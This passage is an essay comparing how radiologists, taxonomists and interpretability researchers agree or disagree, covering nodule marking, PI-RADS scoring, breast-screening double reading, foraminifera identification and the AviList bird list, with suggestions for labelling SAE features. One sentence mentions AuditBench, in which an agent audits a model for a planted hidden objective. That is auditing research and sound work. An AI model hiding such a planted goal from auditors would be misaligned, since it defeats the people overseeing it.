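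*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) describes the finished database of 1,018 scans. Of the 2,669 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least one radiologist marked, all four marked 928 (34.7 per cent).

Researchers use these marks to develop and test software that detects nodules, although no biopsy or other independent evidence established which marks were right. Armato and colleagues call the result an "expert observer truth", and it depends heavily on which experts are chosen. In *Assessment of radiologist performance* (2009), researchers formed panels from different combinations of two or three radiologists and treated each panel's marks as the truth. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89. The other radiologists appeared to find between 51 and 83 per cent of the nodules on average, depending on how the researchers defined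 the truth.

### A gorilla in the scan

In 2013, Drew and colleagues tested whether radiologists searching a lung scan for nodules would notice a picture of a gorilla inserted into a few of its images. Only four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices did, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023).

The experiment shows that a person searching for one thing can miss something else that would be obvious to anyone looking for it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can sometimes make this more likely. The experiment does not show that radiologists are bad at finding nodules, and ignoring irrelevant shapes may even help them search.

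Radiologists can miss medically significant findings that they don't expect. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) identified five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was a real medical finding, such as a large breast mass. According to the review, radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to notice another.

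High agreement can hide this kind of mistake. If each of the 24 radiologists had been asked whether the scan contained a gorilla, 71 per cent of the possible pairs would have agreed, nearly always on the wrong answer.

Something similar may happen when people or AI agents study a network. An interpreter checking attention heads for known roles may overlook a new role. In *AuditBench*, an agent that read summaries mostly about sabotage became worse at finding a planted concern for animal welfare.

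*Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) recommends that radiologists use a consistent search strategy and checklists. These should help a tired or distracted radiologist remember to look for known abnormalities, but a checklist cannot include something nobody expects.

### Two non-specialists who agreed

Two readers can also agree well when both miss much of what they are looking for. In *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020) wanted to label brain scans using the written reports of neuroradiologists, who specialise in brain imaging. To see whether non-specialists could do the labelling, they trained two doctors for six months: a neurologist with ten years' experience and a radiologist in the third year of training.

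Both doctors labelled 2,000 reports for 12 kinds of abnormality, such as tumours and haemorrhages. Their average kappa was 0.64, which researchers commonly regard as substantial agreement. But the trainee found, on average, only 64.4 per cent of the abnormalities that three neuroradiologists identified by consensus, and seldom reported any others.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports mention a haemorrhage, and that two readers each find 32 of them, with independent errors and no false positives. They will agree on about 977 of the reports, with a kappa of 0.63, even though each has missed more than a third of the haemorrhages.

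Wood and colleagues report that the neurologist identified 77.2 per cent of abnormal reports when separating them from normal ones. They do not report the neurologist's accuracy for the 12 categories, which was a harder task. Models trained on the neurologist's labels reproduced some of the errors. When set to detect 90 per cent of abnormal reports, one such model correctly classified 89.5 per cent of the normal ones as normal, compared with 97.7 per cent for a model trained on a neuroradiologist's labels.

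Even specialists who agreed on how to label a report could miss abnormalities that were visible on the scan. When the team checked the labels against the scans, the labels had captured 97.9 per cent of masses such as tumours but only 69.2 per cent of haemorrhages. The reports usually hadn't mentioned the missing abnormalities. Neuroradiologists often write for the doctor who requested the scan, so they may describe slight shrinkage of the brain when the question is dementia and leave it out when the question is an aneurysm.

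### Fixed reporting vocabularies

One way to reduce disagreement is to give all readers the same categories and definitions. Radiologists do this with BI-RADS for mammograms and PI-RADS for prostate MRI scans. PI-RADS scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score means significant cancer is more likely.

*An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* (Abufaraj, Al-Qalalweh and colleagues, September 2026) reported how three experienced radiologists scored scans from 102 men who had all had biopsies. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.75. The table treats a score of 3 or more as a sign of cancer, and its numbers of men are calculated from the paper's percentages.

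| Radiologist | Men with cancer who scored 3 or more (of 60) | Men without cancer who scored below 3 (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 11 |
| 2 | 58 | 17 |
| 3 | 57 | 23 |

The third radiologist correctly cleared twice as many men as the first, despite the high kappa. The weighting helps to explain this, because a disagreement between scores of 2 and 3 counts only a sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5, but here the difference between 2 and 3 decided whether a scan was positive.

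The kappa may also be higher than in ordinary practice. The study included only men who had undergone biopsies, so most scores were 4 or 5, and radiologists tend to agree more on those scores. Abufaraj and colleagues cite earlier studies with kappas of 0.51 to 0.65, and others that found only fair or poor agreement.

Checking scans against biopsies could also overstate a radiologist's accuracy, because the team counted a positive scan as correct if the biopsy found cancer anywhere in the prostate, even if the radiologist had pointed to a different part.

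Abufaraj and colleagues did not compare readings made using PI-RADS with readings made without a shared system. The P-SMART study (*Prostate*, 2026) provides more direct evidence that definitions matter. Forty-three readers said whether each of 156 marked spots was in the base, middle or apex of the prostate, using both the PI-RADS definitions and a simpler set. Kappa was 0.40 with the PI-RADS definitions and 0.57 with the simpler ones.

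These divisions are conventions for describing a location, so agreement is most of what doctors need from them. A diagnosis also has to be correct, and a simpler definition might make radiologists agree more but also miss more cancers.

### Double reading and arbitration

In the English breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the decision goes to arbitration. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women whose two readers had worked independently. The table combines the paper's counts for first and later screening appointments. The cancers include those found at the screening studied, at the next one, or in between.

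| Readers' decisions | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recall | 12,667 | 3,251 | 25.7% |
| Only one recalls | 14,262 | 680 | 4.8% |
| Neither recalls | 374,753 | 2,925 | 0.8% |

A woman whom both readers recalled was about five times as likely to have cancer as a woman whom only one recalled, so agreement between independent readers was useful evidence. But the readers had also agreed not to recall 43 per cent of the women who turned out to have cancer. Some of these cancers may have been invisible or may not have existed yet, so the readers were not necessarily mistaken. The true percentage could be higher, since about a tenth of the women had no data from the next screening.

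Double reading with arbitration seems to have spared thousands of women unnecessary tests without missing many more cancers than either reader would have missed alone. The first readers wanted to recall 20,563 women and the second readers 19,033, but after arbitration the programme recalled 15,979. It found 3,539 cancers at that screening. The first readers had wanted to recall 3,513 women with cancer, and the second readers 3,669, but further tests would probably not have found all of those cancers straight away. This was not a trial of single reading, however, and readers may decide differently when they know that a colleague will read the same image.

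Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. Quinn and colleagues suggest that these readers were recalling different women. If they had only been more willing to recall women than other readers were, they should mostly have recalled the same additional ones. Quinn and colleagues also warn against using kappa here, because recalls are rare. Kappa was 0.62 for both first and later appointments, although the readers agreed on 93.6 per cent of first appointments and 97.2 per cent of later ones.

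Using more than a few readers may add little benefit. In *How Many Annotators Do We Need?*, Wilm, Bertram and colleagues (2020) asked twelve veterinary pathologists to mark the dividing cells in the same 50 images of dog tumours. Each pathologist marked between 1,324 and 4,412 cells. The team then trained models to detect dividing cells and scored them with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every dividing cell and marks nothing else. The median F1 was 0.726 for models trained on one person's labels, 0.750 for those trained on the majority vote of three people, and 0.763 for those trained on the majority vote of eleven.

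The correct answers in that test came from a majority vote of the same twelve pathologists, so adding annotators brought the training labels closer to the test labels, whether or not the training labels became more accurate.

### Training and feedback

Trainees can quickly learn to score scans as experts do. In *Prostate MRI learning curves* (2025), ten radiology trainees and four urology trainees scored 200 prostate scans. Over the first 50 scans, agreement with the reference scores rose by about 24 per cent among the radiology trainees and 30 per cent among the urology trainees, who had no previous imaging experience.

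The reference scores came from experts, who had disagreed on 23.5 per cent of the scans before reaching a consensus. The trainees' progress shows that they learned to score as the experts do, but it doesn't show how many more cancers they would find. Feedback from biopsies could teach them about both scoring and finding cancers.

Practising radiologists get some feedback when they learn what happened to their patients. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* describes a later study in which Elmore and colleagues examined 24 radiologists' readings of 8,734 mammograms from ordinary practice. The younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false alarms as the older ones. The older radiologists had had more time to learn from their results, but they had also trained at a different time, so the comparison can't show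 that feedback reduced their false alarms.

### Reading with AI assistance

Recent studies of AI assistance in reading prostate scans have had mixed results. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), six readers scored scans from 100 men with and without a commercial AI system. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.57 with the AI and 0.58 without it, and accuracy hardly changed. The two residents changed their scores 19 times in response to the AI, while the two experts did so seven times.

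In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* (2026), AI assistance made readers less likely to raise false alarms but more likely to miss cancers. Of the 127 men, 53 had significant cancer. On average, each reader missed 5.2 of these cancers without the AI and 8.2 with it. Average specificity, the share of men without significant cancer whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 59.7 to 67.8 per cent. Nearly all the change came from the less expert readers.

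The AI also reduced the standard deviation in overall accuracy between readers from 5.0 to 2.5 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at consistency would have counted this as an improvement, even though the readers were missing more cancers.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* (2025) reports more favourable results. Three radiologists were better at telling men with any prostate cancer from men without it when they used AI than when they read the same type of scan without it. The less experienced readers seemed to benefit most, but the estimate for them was uncertain enough that they may not have benefited at all.

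AI can also make agreement less informative. If two readers follow the same incorrect suggestion, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. The same applies to feature labels when researchers use one language model to write them all.

### When the reference standard is also an opinion

A biopsy provides evidence that the radiologist did not have, but someone still has to interpret the tissue. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) asked seven specialists to classify 3,152 images of bowel growths as benign or precancerous. On average, two specialists agreed on 72.9 per cent of the images, with a kappa of 0.45. The team used the majority vote as the correct answer, but about one image in six split the specialists four to three, so one changed vote could have reversed the answer.

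Biopsies can still serve as a check on radiologists. Telling two similar growths apart may be much harder than recognising an obvious cancer, and follow-up can show whether a disease developed. But researchers should treat a reference standard as another measurement with its own error rate, especially when it consists of a vote.

### Comparing radiology with interpretability

Like radiologists, interpreters of models differ in strictness and may share blind spots, and researchers sometimes treat earlier interpreters' conclusions as the correct answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, for example, scored an agent against published descriptions of attention heads, so its scores had the same weakness as those of software tested on the lung nodule marks.

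The greatest difference is that radiologists can often learn which of them was right. Doctors broadly agree on what it means for a patient to have cancer, and a biopsy or follow-up can usually show whether the patient has it. Interpreters have no comparable test for which algorithm an ordinary network uses. Researchers can plant an objective in a network to give interpreters a known answer, but that answer covers only the planted behaviour.

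Interpreters of a neural network also have an advantage over radiologists, because they can experiment on the network as often as they like. They can remove part of it to see what changes, then put it back and try something else, which a radiologist cannot do with a shadow in a patient's lung.

Those experiments can settle disagreements about when a unit is active or what removing it does, but they do not always settle what the result means, as the dispute over subspace patching showed. Two radiologists who disagree about a cancer diagnosis, by contrast, can usually settle the question with a biopsy.

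## Agreement between taxonomists

Taxonomists, the biologists who name and classify organisms, may disagree about identification, meaning which known species a specimen belongs to, or about where the boundary between two species lies. Interpreters of neural networks face similar questions. Naming a feature that an SAE has already found resembles identification, while deciding whether "bank" should be one feature or two resembles drawing a boundary. Identifying a specimen should be easier than naming a feature, because taxonomists usually choose from a list of known species, whereas someone labelling a feature has to think of the words.

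### Identifying plankton

In 2003, Culverhouse and colleagues reported that trained people identifying dinoflagellates, a group of single-celled plankton, agreed with their own earlier labels 67 to 83 per cent of the time, but that consensus between people was only 43 per cent. Experts who routinely made a particular distinction did much better, with accuracies of 84 to 95 per cent.

If these people had shared an idea of each species and made only random slips, any two of them would have agreed about as often as one person did with themselves. The lower figure suggests that they had different ideas of what the species look like. The comparison is rough because a whole group reaches consensus less often than a pair does.

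Experts can also do well with many species. In *Automatic classification of field-collected dinoflagellates by artificial neural network*, experts averaged 85 per cent on 23 species, and the best neural network reached 83 per cent.

Workshop slides from PICES (2011), a marine science organisation for the North Pacific, warn that people tend to choose species they expect to find in a sample and labels they have just used. Tired or bored people may get more than half of their identifications wrong.

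### Experience, training and shared teachers

Foraminifera are single-celled sea creatures whose shells collect on the seabed. Researchers count the species in a sample to estimate how warm the sea once was. Fenton, Baranowski and colleagues (2018), in *Factors affecting consistency and accuracy in identifying modern macroperforate planktonic foraminifera*, asked 23 people on a training course to identify 100 shells from 26 species. The four most experienced were the course's teachers.

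| | Four teachers | 19 less experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 79% | 57% |
| Median accuracy when confident | 93% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Kappa here measures agreement with the answers the team treated as correct. With so many species to choose from, people seldom agree by chance, so kappa is close to the percentage agreement.

Agreement was higher for identifications people were confident about (kappa = 0.76) than for those they were unsure about (kappa = 0.21). But confidence was misleading for *Globoconella inflata*. The course had not covered this species, and many people did not know it well enough to consider it, so they confidently misidentified it as the only other species in the sample with the same smooth surface.

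The teachers also largely decided which answers were correct. If all four agreed, their answer stood; otherwise they used a better microscope and reached a consensus with another expert's help. Their 79 per cent therefore partly measures how well they agreed with one another. Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera*, add that all four belonged to the same "taxonomic school", meaning that their training went back to the same teacher, who had also settled the reference answers.

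Al-Sabouni and colleagues tested a more varied group, asking 21 researchers from around the world to identify two sets of 300 shells, one of which had more small specimens. Some researchers examined the shells themselves, glued to slides, and others examined photographs. The team treated the most common answer for each shell as the consensus, although for 20 to 30 per cent of shells no answer had a majority.

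People who examined the larger shells agreed with the consensus 77 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was about eight percentage points lower for the smaller shells, and about seven points lower for photographs than for the shells themselves. People who counted foraminifera routinely agreed with the consensus somewhat more often, and people from the same school tended to give similar answers. People with longer careers did not agree with the consensus more often. Fenton and colleagues, however, found that experience helped, perhaps because their group included beginners.

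Two of the researchers repeated the test a year later. With the larger shells, one of them matched the consensus about 74 per cent of the time on both occasions, but gave the same answer both times for only 68 per cent of the shells. This person had become more consistent about some species and less consistent about others. A stable overall score can therefore hide changes in individual judgements.

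How much the disagreement matters depends on what the identifications are for. When the team used each person's counts to estimate sea temperature, most of the estimates from the slides were within 1°C of the measured value. People had often confused species that live at similar temperatures, or species that hardly affect the calculation. Estimates of diversity were much less reliable. The number of species people found in this one sample varied almost as much as it does between real sites at the same latitude. Similarly, two sets of feature labels may work equally well for predicting a model's output but give very different counts of the concepts it represents.

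### Lumpers and splitters

Taxonomists who identified every specimen perfectly would still disagree if they started from different lists of species. In a blind test in the 1990s, four foraminifera specialists from rival schools studied identical samples from around the time the dinosaurs died out. According to Al-Sabouni and colleagues, the specialists each found between 45 and 59 species in the older samples, but the four lists had only 16 names in common. The specialists had prepared the samples differently, so the test cannot show how much of the disagreement was about species boundaries.

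Taxonomists who prefer a few broad species are called *lumpers*, and those who prefer many narrow ones are called *splitters*. A shift from one approach to the other can change the number of recognized species more than new discoveries do. *Performance of a points-based scoring system for assessing species limits in birds* (2021) reports that a world list from the start of the twentieth century had 18,939 bird species. By 1946 the figure had fallen to 8,616, and recent lists had between 10,175 and 11,158. The paper attributes the recent rise mainly to redrawn species boundaries.

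The number of species also depends on how a species is defined. Under the *biological species concept*, two populations belong to different species if they cannot interbreed successfully. Under the *phylogenetic species concept*, a species is a distinct branch of the evolutionary tree, even if it could interbreed with its neighbours. Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, collected cases in which researchers had classified the same organisms both ways. Surveys that used a phylogenetic concept showed 48 per cent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Changing the definition can therefore make more species appear endangered even if the organisms themselves have not changed. The increase may be smaller in groups that researchers did not think worth classifying both ways.

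The biological species concept is hard to apply to populations that never meet, such as birds on separate islands. In 2010, Tobias and colleagues proposed scoring the differences between two populations in features such as plumage, size and song. They would treat the populations as separate species if the total reached seven points, a threshold they calibrated on 58 pairs of accepted species that live side by side or in neighbouring areas.

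*Performance of a points-based scoring system for assessing species limits in birds* examined 397 new species that BirdLife International, a conservation organisation, had added to its checklist using this rule. Other researchers had since studied 71 of them, and their evidence supported 62 (87 per cent). For 19 of the 62, those researchers had not recommended a split, and the paper inferred support from their data. The paper comes from people who had applied the rule themselves. It has little evidence about species the rule might miss, because later studies covered only six of the 196 populations that the rule left unsplit. Those studies favoured splitting three of the six. Rheindt and Ng (2021), in *Avian taxonomy in turmoil*, criticise the rule as "poorly reproducible" and argue that it may overlook many species that look alike.

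### Four lists of the world's birds

Until recently, scientists and conservation groups used four competing world bird lists. All four included the barn owl, *Tyto alba*, but they did not mean the same birds by it. Conix, Cuypers and Pence (2024), in *Measuring and explaining disagreement in bird taxonomy*, describe the differences:

| List | Populations included in *Tyto alba* | Species made from these owls |
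|---|---|---|
| BirdLife | Old World, New World, eastern and Andaman Islands | 1 |
| Clements | The same, except the Andaman Islands | 2 |
| Howard and Moore | The same as Clements, except an Australian population | 3 |
| IOC | Old World only | 4 |

The lists also disagreed about some Caribbean owls, which BirdLife assigned to a different species. All four lists recognised *Tyto alba*, so someone who compared only the names might miss most of these disagreements.

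Conix and colleagues therefore compared the groups of birds that the names referred to. The four lists fully agreed on 62 per cent of the 12,730 groups that at least one of them treated as a species. The remaining 38 per cent was more than three times the disagreement that an earlier comparison of names had suggested.

| Kind of conflict | Share of groups |
|---|---|
| One list recognises a group that another does not recognise at all | 19.9% |
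| The lists recognise the same group, but as a species or a subspecies | 12.0% |
| The lists agree on the group and its rank, but not its name | 8.0% |

This way of counting can make one dispute look like several. If two lists disagree about whether a population of island birds belongs to species X or species Y, they recognise four different groups: X with the island birds, X without them, Y with them and Y without them. Conix and colleagues reply that merging such cases would hide how many separate judgements the lists disagree about. Disagreement is also lower between pairs of lists than across all four, as it was for the radiologists who read the same mammograms. Ignoring differences in names, two lists disagreed on 17 per cent of groups on average, usually because one list differed from the other three.

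Sharing a definition of species did not guarantee agreement. The BirdLife list and the Howard and Moore list both used the biological species concept, yet they disagreed most, at 24 per cent. The lists that disagreed least, at 7.5 per cent, were IOC and Clements, which used different concepts. Howard and Moore had not updated their list since 2014, so some of the disagreements arose because the compilers had considered different evidence.

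More research may not resolve disagreements about boundaries. Conix and colleagues used web pages, scientific papers and recorded sightings to estimate how well studied each bird was. Better-studied birds had fewer conflicts about rank, but as many or slightly more about which groups to recognise. This is only a correlation, and disputed birds may attract more study. Still, it gives reason to doubt that examining a network for longer will necessarily lead interpreters to divide its activity in the same way.

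### How AviList reached one answer

In June 2025, a group of ornithologists published AviList, a unified list of bird species. It has 11,131 species and settles more than 1,000 disagreements between earlier lists, according to *AviList* (2025), the paper that introduced it.

AviList began with discussions in 2016 between people from the competing lists. The teams behind the IOC, Clements and BirdLife lists joined, along with committees for North and South America, but Howard and Moore's team declined. A taxonomic committee began work in February 2020, starting with ducks, geese and swans, where one question was whether the Mexican duck is a separate species from the mallard. It completed the last group in July 2024. Members debated each disagreement and settled it by open majority vote. They sometimes went beyond the existing options, adopting a new arrangement for one group of swallows and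 splitting the island thrush into 16 species.

Under the current rules (AviList 2026), the committee must use the biological species concept and consider all the available evidence. Its six to twelve members each have one vote and act as individuals rather than as representatives of an organisation. If a vote is tied, members reconsider, and the chair breaks any tie that remains. Anyone may challenge a decision, and AviList promises to publish the committee's discussions after each annual revision. The rules also state that the list is "not a prescriptive classification", so researchers can still propose other boundaries.

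The partner lists are now adopting these decisions. eBird (2025), the bird-recording project that uses the Clements list, reported that its classification was almost fully aligned with AviList. eBird still recognized 11,167 species, 36 more than AviList's first version. BirdLife expected its adoption to take up to five years, because it has to reassess the extinction risk of hundreds of birds.

A single list makes it much easier to combine data and write conservation laws. But the committee agrees by voting, which does not show that the species boundaries are right. Once the partner lists follow AviList, their agreement will no longer be independent evidence. The committee's published discussions will then be more informative than a comparison of lists, because they can show which boundaries the members found hard to decide.

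### What type specimens and naming codes settle

Taxonomists worked together long before they had a shared list, partly because they have strict rules for names. Under the international code for naming animals, anyone who names a new species must publish a description that explains how it differs from others. They must also designate a *type specimen*, usually a single preserved animal in a museum, to which the name is permanently attached. If another taxonomist later splits the species, the part that contains the type specimen keeps the name. If someone merges two species, the combined species normally takes the older name.

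Taxonomists decide where a species' boundaries are, and these rules then determine its name. All four uses of *Tyto alba* follow the rules, because each includes the population that the type specimen came from. AviList has one committee for boundaries and another for names.

Evidence about ancestry bears on whether to divide a genus, and the naming rules then determine which part keeps the old name. A recent proposal about wrens shows how this works. In a June update, AviList (2026) explains that evidence about ancestry might require moving the Eurasian wren, *Troglodytes troglodytes*, and two close relatives out of their genus. The name *Troglodytes* would stay with a North American wren outside this group, because that bird is the type for the genus. The Eurasian wren would become *Nannus troglodytes*.

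Researchers also deposit *voucher specimens*, which are examples of the organisms they studied, so that others can check the identifications later. Specialists occasionally re-examine the specimens and names in an entire group and publish a revision. Older studies remain usable because readers can use the types and vouchers to work out which organisms the names referred to. Photographs may not be an adequate substitute for specimens, since agreement was lower for photographed foraminifera.

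### What interpretability could borrow

A publicly released model and SAE dictionary give interpreters something like a type specimen. Two people who disagree about feature 4,000 in a particular dictionary can be sure they are discussing the same feature. The two teams that studied group multiplication lacked this advantage at first because each had trained its own networks.

Researchers could store a feature's activations with the text that produced them, to serve as voucher specimens do in taxonomy. Publishing only the top ten passages would be more like keeping a photograph, because others could not check how the feature behaves when it is weakly active. A good label could also serve as a taxonomist's published diagnosis does, by saying how the feature differs from similar ones. For example, the label "'stop' after 'don't'" distinguishes a feature from others that respond to "stop", which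 the label "stop" alone would not do.

Labels would also need version numbers. If an interpreter broadens the label "song titles", the feature's permanent identifier should stay the same, and a record should show who changed the label and on what evidence. Readers of an older paper could then look up what a label meant at the time. As with names in taxonomy, the record would not show which label is right.

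Interpreters can determine what belongs to a given SAE feature more exactly than taxonomists can determine what belongs to a species. A type specimen fixes a species' name, but nobody can tell from it alone which other animals belong to the species. An SAE feature has exact weights, so anyone with the model can calculate which passages activate it. Interpreters therefore disagree mainly about how to describe those passages.

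But the boundary may come from the SAE rather than the model. A population of owls exists whether or not anyone lists it, so another expedition can look for it. Another SAE trained on the same model may contain no matching feature, as Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the random starting weights. If all interpreters used one released dictionary, they might agree more just because they had stopped looking at alternatives. A feature that reappears in several independently trained dictionaries would be a better candidate for a permanent name.

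Dictionary size creates a similar problem. Training a larger SAE may split one "bank" feature into two, much as a taxonomist splits a species, but without the researcher having examined that particular case. Taxonomists can at least argue from evidence about ancestry or interbreeding. Interpreters could look for comparable evidence by amplifying each feature separately. If one makes the model write about rivers and the other about money, the split matches a difference in the model's behavior. If both have the same effects, the split may reflect only the size of the dictionary.
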